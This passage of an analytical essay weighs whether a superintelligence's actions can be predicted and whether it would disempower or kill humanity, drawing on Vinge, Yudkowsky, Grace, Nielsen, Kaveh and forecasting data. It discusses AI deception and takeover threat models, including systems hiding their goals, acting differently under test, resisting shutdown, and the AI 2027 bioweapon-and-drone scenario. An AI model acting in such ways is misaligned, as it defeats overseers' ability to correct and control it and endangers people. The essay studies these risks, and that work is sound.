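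Vinge's essay is less absolute than its slogan. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed signs that it was near, including machines taking over higher and higher levels of work. In 1998 he answered a group of critics, among them Robin Hanson, who thought that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in general terms. Vinge admitted he had no decisive reply. He still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend only the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted this and disputed the timing instead. Most people would grant that our descendants a billion years from now may be hard to imagine, but Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

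The weaker claim is also the only one useful to somebody worried about AI. If people could foresee nothing at all, they would have no reason to build a safeguard, because it would be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that people can't predict a smarter agent's actions, but he argues that they can still know something about what will happen. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't have predicted every move. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict how a game would end better than they could predict the next move. LessWrong calls this Vingean uncertainty,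 which means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure it will achieve its goal.

A thought experiment on LessWrong uses a second player, RandomBlue, to show how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to your probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about the next move for both players, but you expect their games to go very differently.

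Suppose a game contains 40 critical positions. In each one you see two plausible moves, only one of which avoids a loss, and you give each a probability of 50% because you can't tell which is right. Deep Blue chooses correctly nearly every time. RandomBlue picks between the moves using your probabilities, so its chance of getting all 40 right is about one in a trillion. Your uncertainty causes RandomBlue to make mistakes, but it doesn't affect how Deep Blue plays. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed something, whereas the same kind of surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

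As a commenter on *Expected creative surprises* points out, though, you can be confident of beating someone who picks legal moves at random. That confidence comes from knowing that most legal moves are bad, whereas confidence about Deep Blue's result comes from what you know about the player.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. To do so, you have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city. A commenter adds that there is nothing mysterious about this, since a thermostat also lets you predict a room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on.

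A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, objects that people could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. This is correct, and the principle applies only to people without the machine's help. The objection also suggests running a copy of a system somewhere safe to see what it does. But this reveals only how the system behaves in the situations tested, and the system might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

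### Why a chessboard is a poor model of the world

People can already play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so even a more intelligent player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. A rich domain, by contrast, is an area of activity in which a more capable searcher keeps finding better strategies. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* gives two conditions. The possibilities must be too many and too irregular for people to find all the best strategies by searching, and the known rules must not let people easily prove that some event can't happen.

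A huge number of possibilities is not enough alone to stop a genius from finding the right one. A combination lock with six digits has a million settings, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. If guessing were the only option, a genius would need about 500,000 attempts on average, the same as anyone else, but a genius with other options might drill the lock, listen to it or persuade the owner to open it.

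Real chess games have the same kind of loophole. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win that aren't chess moves, such as bribing the opponent, drugging the opponent, or swapping pieces while nobody is looking. Even simple programs sometimes find such loopholes. The Alignment Forum article describes an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, that was supposed to produce a clock circuit but instead formed a radio from the transistors.

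An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when it has options there that people can't hold in their minds, so they can't say precisely what it can and can't do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach into the wider world and upset the table. A system can therefore be cognitively uncontainable in one domain but not in another.

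In the ordinary form, people fail to think of the plan. There is also a stronger form, in which the agent knows facts that people don't, so they couldn't tell that the plan would work even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would have understood the idea of running river water over the walls. The same person would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because an air conditioner depends on facts about gases that nobody knew then.

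The strong form can occur in biology, because nobody has a complete list of the ways molecules can affect a cell. The facts of geopolitics are more familiar, but the possible moves include anything a government, company or individual might do, and the players can change the rules as they go. A superintelligence working in either field could therefore surprise people in ways that Deep Blue could not.

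This doesn't mean that everything is possible there. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but as Arbital notes, no agent could plausibly use that pull to control anything. To show that a plan might work, someone has to identify an influence large and regular enough to use for control.

### When nobody knows the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program, but nobody can inspect a trained system and see what goal it has learned. In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the chess example therefore offers no reassurance about trained systems. They describe a robot trained to find the red square in a maze. Like the agent that kept returning to the coin's old spot, it might have learned the wrong goal, in this case a preference for red ground, and nobody would know until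 it was outside and had red paint to put on the ground.

They conclude that predicting what a system will do is a more basic problem than giving it good goals, since nobody can tell whether its goals are good without predicting its behavior. They also say that if a "goal" is merely a summary of how a system tends to behave, using the goal to predict the behavior is circular. This last point seems too strong, because people infer what their friends want from how those friends have behaved, and usually predict them well. Past behavior would be a weaker guide to a superintelligence, which would have options unlike any it had in testing.

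If we don't know a superintelligence's goal, both its actions and their outcome are uncertain. A passenger who doesn't know the driver's destination can't predict the turns or where the car will end up. A better driver is more likely to get there, but that doesn't help the passenger predict where it is. Some things are still predictable. In an example from LessWrong, nobody can work out the purpose of an enormous alien machine, but an engineer might still recognise its pipes and power cables, because many purposes require moving energy around. How much we can predict about a superintelligence this way depends on which goals it might have.

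Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people. Yudkowsky already concedes this, and the proof doesn't rule out predicting the result of those actions.

Another proof, by Alfonseca and colleagues, shows that no program can correctly judge the safety of every possible AI. It uses the halting problem, the established result that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof describes an AI that runs whatever program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops. A checker that worked for every AI would work for this one, and would thereby solve the halting problem. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no method can tell whether an arbitrary program works as a calculator, and engineers still make reliable calculators.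 They do it by building programs simple enough to check.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own argument is that no simple method can predict an intelligent system's decisions. If one could, the system could use it on itself and know its decision in advance, but they hold that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. They admit that this premise rests on intuition, and it is doubtful in the cases that matter most. Many people know without deliberating that they won't murder a neighbour, even though they couldn't say how they will spend the evening. Safety needs only that kind of broad prediction, and a very high probability would be very useful even without certainty.

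Not knowing what means a superintelligence would use also weakens any defence that blocks a list of known methods. Suppose there are 100 workable ways to break into a system, and its defenders think of 95 and block them. An attacker who picks one way at random fails 95% of the time, but an attacker who can search all 100 will find one of the five left open. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes the same problem in AI systems, where forbidding one strategy leads a capable system to the nearest strategy that is still allowed.

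A defence works better if it doesn't depend on guessing the attack. A laboratory that checks orders for the genes of known germs can miss a new one, while good air filters catch airborne germs whether or not anyone has identified them. But air filters don't stop germs in water, so even a general defence assumes something about how the harm will arrive.

### Limits that would still apply

A superintelligence would also find the world hard to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would allow about ten more doublings, extending the forecast by only about 20 days. A millionfold improvement would extend it by about 40. Knowing every law of physics exactly would not help, because the consequences of those laws would still have to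 be worked out, as the blog essay *The Structure of Opacity* points out. Thinking can't replace missing data either. If a secret has left no trace in anything a system can observe, the system has to go and look for it.

Because of these limits, we can be less confident about outcomes than we can in chess, even when we know an agent's goal. Even the best poker player loses many hands. But an agent doesn't always need a long forecast. A driver can get to the airport by reacting to each traffic light instead of predicting it, and a superintelligence could likewise adjust its plans as events unfolded. Chaos therefore protects people mostly against plans that have to work the first time or that leave no chance to correct course.

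Evidence on how much intelligence helps in predicting world events is accumulating quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best AI forecasting programs by about 20 points per question in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on standard questions.

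AI has caught up with people at predicting world events but has not pulled far ahead, whereas in mathematics it has done things that no person had managed. One explanation is that world events involve so much chance that nobody can predict them much better than the best forecasters already do. Another is that AI has only just caught up and will keep improving. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which reviews research on human expertise, gives more support to the second. It concludes that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on people, perhaps even in fields that are now too hard for them. A few more seasons of these contests should help show which explanation is right.

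It would be useful if AI forecasters could predict the effects of more advanced AI. That requires conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what would happen if, for example, a company released a certain system or a government banned it. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the tasks at which AI's skill is still unknown.

Physical limits allow some predictions that hold whatever a superintelligence wants. It could not send a signal faster than light or get more work out of a machine than the energy put in. If Forethought is right that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, a thousandfold expansion at that rate would take about ten years, whatever the factories made. Vinge had once suggested that superhuman minds could reach any goal people could clearly state and measure, but in 1998 he agreed that some such goals are unattainable.

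But some limits are more reliable than others. Conservation of energy has survived every test. A one-year doubling time is based on what engineers can foresee now, so it may underestimate how fast growth could be, just as the person looking at the drawing of an air conditioner would have underestimated how much cooling is possible. A budget limits a system only if the system can't earn, borrow or steal more. A limit on physical growth also does little to rule out some kinds of harm, because a virus needs very little energy to spread.

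### How well people have forecast AI

People also try to predict how AI itself will develop before it reaches superintelligence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

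| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
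| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still badly underestimated it in mathematics. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

AI progress has been slower than some forecasters expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on one coding test by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment from AI by now.

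Most of the misses in the table come from the same burst of progress, so they amount to fewer separate errors than they seem to. Most are also in the same direction, which people can correct for. Todd traced his own misses to two mistakes. He had assumed that progress might fall back towards its older, slower trend, and he had treated test scores as rising by equal steps, when early scores tend to multiply. A rise from 2% to 4% should have led him to expect 10% to become 20%, but he expected something closer to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

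The record is therefore a good reason to expect capabilities to arrive sooner than cautious forecasters predict, and to allow for large errors. It is only indirect evidence about Vinge's claim, because predicting a test score is different from predicting what a superintelligence would do, and nobody has a track record of doing the latter.

### Two mistakes about the unknown

A detailed story of how a superintelligence would cause a disaster is always improbable, even if each step is likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of about 11%. But the risk is the chance that at least one of all the possible stories comes true. With 20 independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 1%, that chance is about 18%. Sceptics often reject the risk if nobody can give a convincing story, but people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing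 the route to it, as a novice playing Deep Blue can expect to lose without being able to describe the checkmate.

The sceptics are still right to ask for evidence. The novice knows Deep Blue's goal and can study its previous games, but nobody has either kind of evidence about a superintelligence. Adding up imagined routes to disaster until the total is alarming is not a substitute for it. Someone who can't supply a scenario should at least give reasons to think that the system would be capable enough to cause a disaster, that it might act in a way that led to one, and that general defences would not stop it.

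An action can be unpredictable and still be good, as when a doctor chooses an unfamiliar treatment and it works. So it is also a mistake to treat our inability to predict a superintelligence's actions as proof of doom. Vinge called human extinction "one possibility", but he also imagined a universe that people never really understood but that was full of benevolent gods.

No one can work out a probability of extinction from ignorance alone. Someone who has no idea whether people will survive or go extinct might give each outcome 50%. Someone else might divide the future into extinction, disempowerment and continued human control, and by the same reasoning give extinction 33%. They know equally little about superintelligence, and their figures differ only because they listed different outcomes.

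## Judging whether people would survive effects of that size

Human life depends on many conditions, such as breathable air, bearable temperatures and enough sunlight to grow food. A big enough change in any of them could kill everyone, which is the simplest reason to think large effects are dangerous. But, as Grace and Young object, electricity and even a butterfly's wingbeat can have large effects without threatening extinction.

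### From size to danger

A toy model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, helps to answer these objections. Suppose people survive as long as one condition stays within 3 units of its present value, and a new technology shifts that condition by a random amount in either direction. If the standard deviation of the shift, which describes its typical size, is 1 unit, the chance of survival is 99.7%. If it is 5 units, the chance is 45%. If ten independent conditions must all stay within range, those chances fall to 97% and 0.04%.

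In this model, a technology adds risk only if it makes extreme shifts more common. A small act with large consequences changes the future without making it riskier, like drawing a different number from the same distribution.

Electricity is a better objection, since it changed daily life almost everywhere. But most of what it changed, such as how late people could read and how fast they could send messages, had little to do with whether they could stay alive. People also chose these changes, and when wiring caused fires, engineers added fuses. Burning coal for electricity has shifted one condition that everyone depends on, the climate, though by far less than it would take to kill everyone. The model should therefore measure how far a technology shifts the conditions people need, after people have corrected what they can, rather than the total size of its effects.

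The size of an effect still matters, because mistakes about larger effects tend to do more harm. If a firework were two and a half times as strong as its maker expected, it might burn somebody's hand. In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, made an error of the same proportion when they expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima blast, and the unexpected fallout caused many deaths, according to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026).

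The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibilities that someone or something steers the effects, that the conditions are linked, and that people adapt. The table shows how much each could matter.

| Version of the model | Survival with one condition | Survival with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift, standard deviation 1 | 99.7% | 97% |
| Random shift, standard deviation 5 | 45% | 0.04% |
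| The same, but all the conditions move together | 45% | 45% |
| The same total shift in 25 smaller steps, with people adapting fully after each | 93% | 51% |
| Standard deviation 5, but people reverse four fifths of every shift | 99.7% | 97% |
| Standard deviation 1, plus a push of 5 units in one direction | 2% | Almost zero |

The fourth row shows why speed matters for survival. The 25 steps add up to a shift as large as the one in the second row, but after each step the range that people can live in moves to fit the new conditions. With ten conditions, people then have about an even chance of surviving, while the same shift in one jump would almost certainly kill everyone.

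Steering makes the biggest difference to survival, and it can help or harm people. People who can reverse most of a large change are as safe as people who face a small one. A steady push in a bad direction is deadlier than any of the random versions, even though its random part is small. A superintelligence would be very good at steering, so its effects would be much less random than those of an accident or a storm.

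People might also keep control over a narrower range of conditions than they could survive. People have lived in deserts and in the Arctic with simple tools, while governments can collapse under much less strain. If people kept control only while a single condition stayed within 1 unit of its present value, their chance of keeping it would be 68% with a standard deviation of 1 and 16% with a standard deviation of 5. In many of the outcomes where people survived, they would then have lost control, though the model can't show whether the loss would be permanent.

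### Steering towards the wrong goal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky has long worked, argues that a superintelligence would make the world unlivable for people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build one with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

MIRI's argument starts from the claim that AI won't stop at human level. In the board game Go, AI had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, and within a year it never lost one to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can also give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited how large evolution could make the human brain. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence is very likely to behave as though it has goals, that these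 are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, gives reasons for each step before criticising them. Companies want systems with goals because a customer can give the system an objective and leave the planning to it. The goals may be wrong because nobody knows a reliable way to give an AI a particular goal, and because an AI with a bad goal can be useful for a while. For example, an AI whose only goal was company revenue might earn its owner a lot of money before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harmed everyone else.

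Goals that are compatible in principle can still compete for resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but if the two projects together need more energy than there is, each person has a reason to take it from the other. In the same way, an AI whose goal had nothing to do with people could want the land, energy and materials that people use. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

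Harm can then follow as a side effect, without any hostility. Heat is one example. If a machine economy on Earth used a thousand times as much energy as people do now, and got it from nuclear power, its waste heat would equal about 10% of incoming sunlight. A rough calculation puts the resulting warming at about 10°C. Two more doublings of energy use would raise it to more than 30°C, which well-cooled machines could tolerate and most crops couldn't. (Solar power would add less heat, because it mostly uses sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway.)

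The steps lead more directly to disempowerment than to extinction. A system that wants resources, and doesn't want people to interfere, has a reason to take control from them. For everyone to die, the system's activities would also have to destroy something that every human needs, or the system would have to find killing people easier than working around them. An AI might also have a goal that it could satisfy with few resources, or one that concerned only the near future, and Grace notes that goals like these don't lead to an interest in controlling everything.

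### Whether it would have dangerous goals

Much of Grace's criticism concerns what it means to have a goal. A perfect maximiser always does whatever best serves its goal, and for most goals that would include taking control of anything useful. No real system is like this, because working out the best action in every situation takes more computing power than exists. Real systems lie on a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and, further along, a system that manages the heating, upgrades the house, pays for research and eventually builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

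The danger comes from AIs that maximise very strongly, but customers may prefer more moderate ones. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways. If strong maximising leads to disaster, weaker maximising should cause smaller problems first, and companies would have a reason to stop there. Grace pictures an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would, without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains. She accepts that companies would still build systems with more independence than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the harm.

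A system might also become a better maximiser by removing contradictions from its preferences, but Grace doubts that this would always work. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

Part of this case is out of date. In 2022 Grace could imagine an economy where most demand was for tools like image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, says he thinks developers were always likely to build more independent systems, since assistants, trading programs and military robots all work better when they can act on their own. He adds that markets were already rewarding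 this independence more than safety. But he doesn't show that they reward the extreme kind of maximising, so the main part of Grace's objection still stands.

She also objects that an AI's goals may be only slightly wrong. People's values differ, and most people would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out one component of human values, such as boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace compares this to calling faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. An AI trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose when it draws a face, though a child drawing from memory might.

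The comparison with faces is a good reply to anyone who expects developers to write out human values by hand, but it is less convincing for a system that searches hard for the best possible outcome. An AI that can recognise faces is useful for sorting photographs, but searching for the image it scores as most face-like can produce a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. Small errors in what a system has learned about human values could matter in the same way once it could choose from a much wider range of actions. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the values its developers want. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything.

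*The bullseye framework*, an online essay against predictions of doom, argues that nobody draws an AI at random from all possible minds, and that an AI that wanted to scream profanities at everyone would not last long in development. This is a fair reply to the argument that an AI's goals will probably be bad because most possible goals are. But developers can reject only the systems whose faults they detect, so the reply is much weaker for a system that hides its goals.

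Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The essay is partly a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. If Carlsmith is right, showing that a system has the wrong goals isn't enough to show that it's dangerous. Someone would also have to show that those goals would lead it to act dangerously when it had the chance, and researchers can't safely test this by giving a superintelligence that chance.

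### What the good behavior of current AIs shows

Patel introduced his November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil by saying that one of them thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him. He expects that, unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably have lost control in a couple of years, with misaligned AIs "running the show", but he doesn't expect everyone to be dead by then. People who worry about AI sometimes combine disempowerment and extinction themselves. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes an estimate by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that covers being dead, being enslaved, and being unable to live normally because of a war.

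If people lost control, their fate would depend on how the AIs treated them. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well AIs that far exceed humanity in numbers and thinking power would treat people, and about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

There are good reasons to give this evidence some weight. Current AIs are the only ones we can observe, and developers have mostly succeeded in training them to be helpful and considerate. If training usually produced hostile systems that were hard to correct, it would be strange for so many current AIs to seem nice. Developers may also use similar methods to train the first superintelligence.

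No current AI has been able to take over the world, so none has shown that it would choose not to. If a million ordinary conversations contain no serious misconduct, the true rate in similar conversations is probably below about three in a million. But we can infer very little from that about what the same system would do with an army, because none of those conversations gave it comparable power. The record is also weaker evidence if the system can tell when people are watching. Good behavior would be better evidence if it continued as researchers gave AIs more power and less supervision in realistic tests.

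An AI can also be nice to the people it talks to and still have worrying views about humanity. Gundlach (2026) asked several current models about humanity's long-term future in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* The models seemed fairly comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even when the change is involuntary. They generally accepted people handing decisions to AI if this made everyone much better off. They rejected bargains with rogue AIs, but some endorsed extreme measures such as sabotage to stop a threat from AI.

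This exploratory test took about two weeks, was meant to cost less than $20 to run, and used code written by AI. A model's answer to a question about the far future may not predict what the model would do. The result is still a useful warning, because a system that brought about such a future might see it as kind. But if no living humans remained, it would be extinction, whatever the digital minds thought of it.

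### How powerful groups treat weaker ones

According to the second-species argument, a more intelligent AI would dominate people as people dominate other animals. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI like a separate species. Their objection is weaker for a superintelligence that acts on its own for long periods, because the comparison depends on what the system can do, which has little to do with biology.

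Grace and Young object that human dominance may come more from culture than from individual brainpower, because people can store knowledge and pass it on. But this may make matters worse, because copies of an AI could share what they learned faster and more exactly than people can, so a superintelligence would probably have the advantage in culture too. Grace and Young also point out that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't dominated them. This counts against a general link between intelligence and power among animals, though neither elephants nor beetles can accumulate technology. Humans are the only species we know of that can, which is too few cases to give strong evidence for a rule.

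The argument supports disempowerment much better than extinction. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests, but they still exist. People have driven some species extinct, protected others and bred chickens by the billion. We can't tell from dominance alone which of these would happen to humans.

Relations between countries seem more encouraging. Grace and Young observe that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today but don't wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. But Nielsen points out that colonial powers destroyed or oppressed indigenous populations, often out of indifference more than malice, because these people were in the way. Looking only at the weaker countries that exist today also makes the record seem better than it was, because they are the ones that survived.

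The reasons weaker countries survive may also not apply to a superintelligence. A conqueror often wants the population's labour and taxes, has to worry about resistance, and may face the victim's allies or objections at home. A superintelligence with capable robots wouldn't need human labour, and people might have no effective way to resist. The last two reasons could still apply. If several AI systems had comparable power, some of them might protect people, and a system that cared about people even a little might spare them if doing so barely hindered its other goals. People still might not regain control in either case.

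### Whether it could kill everyone

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and writer of hard science fiction, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that people who predict extinction write tens of thousands of words on how a superintelligence could become misaligned, then explain how it kills everyone in two or three vague paragraphs. He has always assumed that such a system was possible, but he doubts that it would have good reason to cause a near-total extinction, or the means to do it.

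Kaveh's main example is the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings, one where developers slow down and one where they race ahead. In the race ending, as he describes it, an AI called Consensus-1 kills people in 2030 because they are a nuisance to its plan of "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the few survivors in places such as bunkers.

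Kaveh replies that hauling enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He also thinks that nobody could coordinate a worldwide attack without being caught preparing it. In his view, people who assume otherwise imagine the physical world as a computer to be hacked.

A simple calculation supports him about large operations. If preparations at each site had an independent 5% chance of giving the plan away, an attack that needed 100 sites would stay secret only 0.6% of the time, but one that needed a dozen would stay secret 54% of the time. The strength of his objection therefore depends on how much equipment the attack needs and how many places it involves. Destroying something usually takes much less material than building it, so the time it takes to build a machine civilisation is a poor guide to how long an attack would take.

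Killing the last survivors is harder than killing most people. If a disease infected everyone and killed 99% of them, about 80 million people would be left. If only 100 isolated groups remained, and each had an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 0.003%. The last groups are in much greater danger if something is looking for them, which is presumably why the scenario includes drones. A disaster that nobody directs could kill nearly everyone and still be very unlikely to cause extinction, unless it destroyed something every group needed to survive.

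Michael Nielsen takes the risk seriously, but some of his reasoning supports Kaveh. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that a superintelligence couldn't make every discovery just by thinking. Physicists needed an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson, however clever they were. Even someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power couldn't work out that human bodies use DNA without examining one, because that depends on how life happened to evolve. A superintelligence would therefore need experiments to learn much of biology, and experiments take equipment and time.

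Nielsen also answers the complaint that the scenarios are vague. He argues that a convincing description of how to kill everyone would be a set of instructions, so responsible people shouldn't publish one. And any plan people can describe in full, he says, doesn't need superhuman intelligence. He admits that this difficulty makes it hard to argue either side well.

The objection about logistics is most persuasive against a fast, secret attack. A system that people trusted could build factories openly, with their help, for many years. By the time it no longer needed people, it might control the supply chains that Kaveh thinks it couldn't duplicate. So his argument gives us reason to expect people to survive while they can still interfere, but little reason to expect it after permanent disempowerment, when a system could take decades to carry out its plans. The system would still need a reason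 to kill people who no longer threatened it, and whether it had one would depend on its goals.

The date in the title also matters. Delays in moving materials are a good reason to doubt extinction within four years, but "probably ever" is a much larger claim, since a bottleneck could delay extinction by twenty years without preventing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, likewise rejects extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that the constant focus on such scenarios has made AI's real harms worse.

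### An obedient system and cheap weapons

MIRI's argument fails if a superintelligence does what people want. Nielsen thinks people might still be in great danger, because the underlying problem is the power such a system would create, whoever held it. Deep understanding of nature tends to bring dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and computing, and also helped produce nuclear weapons.

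Nielsen worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple ways to cause destruction on an enormous scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" says that such recipes exist. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen lists four things that people could hope for:

1. No such recipe exists.
2. If one exists, a superintelligence can't find it.
3. If a superintelligence finds it, safeguards keep people from learning it.
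4. If people learn it, nobody who wants to use it is able to.

Any one of these would be enough, though Nielsen doubts them all. The first has some support from natural history, because if a small, simple arrangement of matter could destroy the world, chance might already have produced it somewhere in billions of years. But designers can make things that chance never would, so this argument is reassuring mainly about accidents. Biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones, until some came to fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Many of these scientists publicly gave up the work. The example suggests that some dangerous things are possible that evolution never produced, and that people sometimes notice such dangers in time.

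The third hope depends on what every developer does. Nielsen points out that a company's safe system doesn't stop armies, criminals or idealists from using the same methods to build a less restricted one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a freely available model could be retrained for only a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic germ. So one laboratory can solve MIRI's problem for its own system by aligning it, but other developers can still build dangerous ones.

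The fourth hope seems weakest when many people have access. If only one person in 100 million were willing and able to use such a recipe, there would be about 80 such people in the world. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders wanted, largely because the cult lacked skills that a superintelligence could supply.

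This is a strong argument that obedience isn't enough for safety, but a weaker one about extinction. Nielsen's argument includes recipes that kill more than 90% of people, and Nielsen openly uses "existential risk" as shorthand for catastrophes that might kill "only" hundreds of millions. Killing 90% of people would leave about 800 million alive. Nielsen adds that war and the collapse of infrastructure could then kill many of the survivors. That is plausible, but they would have to kill all of the survivors to cause extinction.

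Such a catastrophe also would not automatically disempower humanity. Nielsen thinks the mere availability of such weapons could lead to extreme surveillance and dictatorship. A human dictatorship would be terrible for nearly everyone, but humans would still be in control, and later generations might overthrow it.

### Whether the danger needs a fast rise

Much of the debate about survival assumes an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist and blogger Noah Smith says that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon start improving itself and whether to slow it down before it does. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion.

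In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) discuss the use of AI to make biological weapons, which Smith considers the most pressing issue facing humanity. This threat doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Germs often kill as a side effect of spreading and reproducing, but a person with AI could design one to kill on purpose, and Smith thinks plenty of people would ask for that. Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, which shows that someone can reject a fast rise and still worry about mass death.

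This kind of misuse requires AI to reach a certain level of capability, which steady progress would eventually achieve. Suppose the danger begins when AI is 64 times as capable as it is now, and defences take five years to build. If capability doubles every six months, the danger begins in three years, two years before the defences are ready. If it doubles every two years, the danger begins in 12 years, seven years after they are ready. The doubling time stays constant in both cases, so neither is an intelligence explosion. For misuse, the important question is whether people can prepare before AI reaches a dangerous level.

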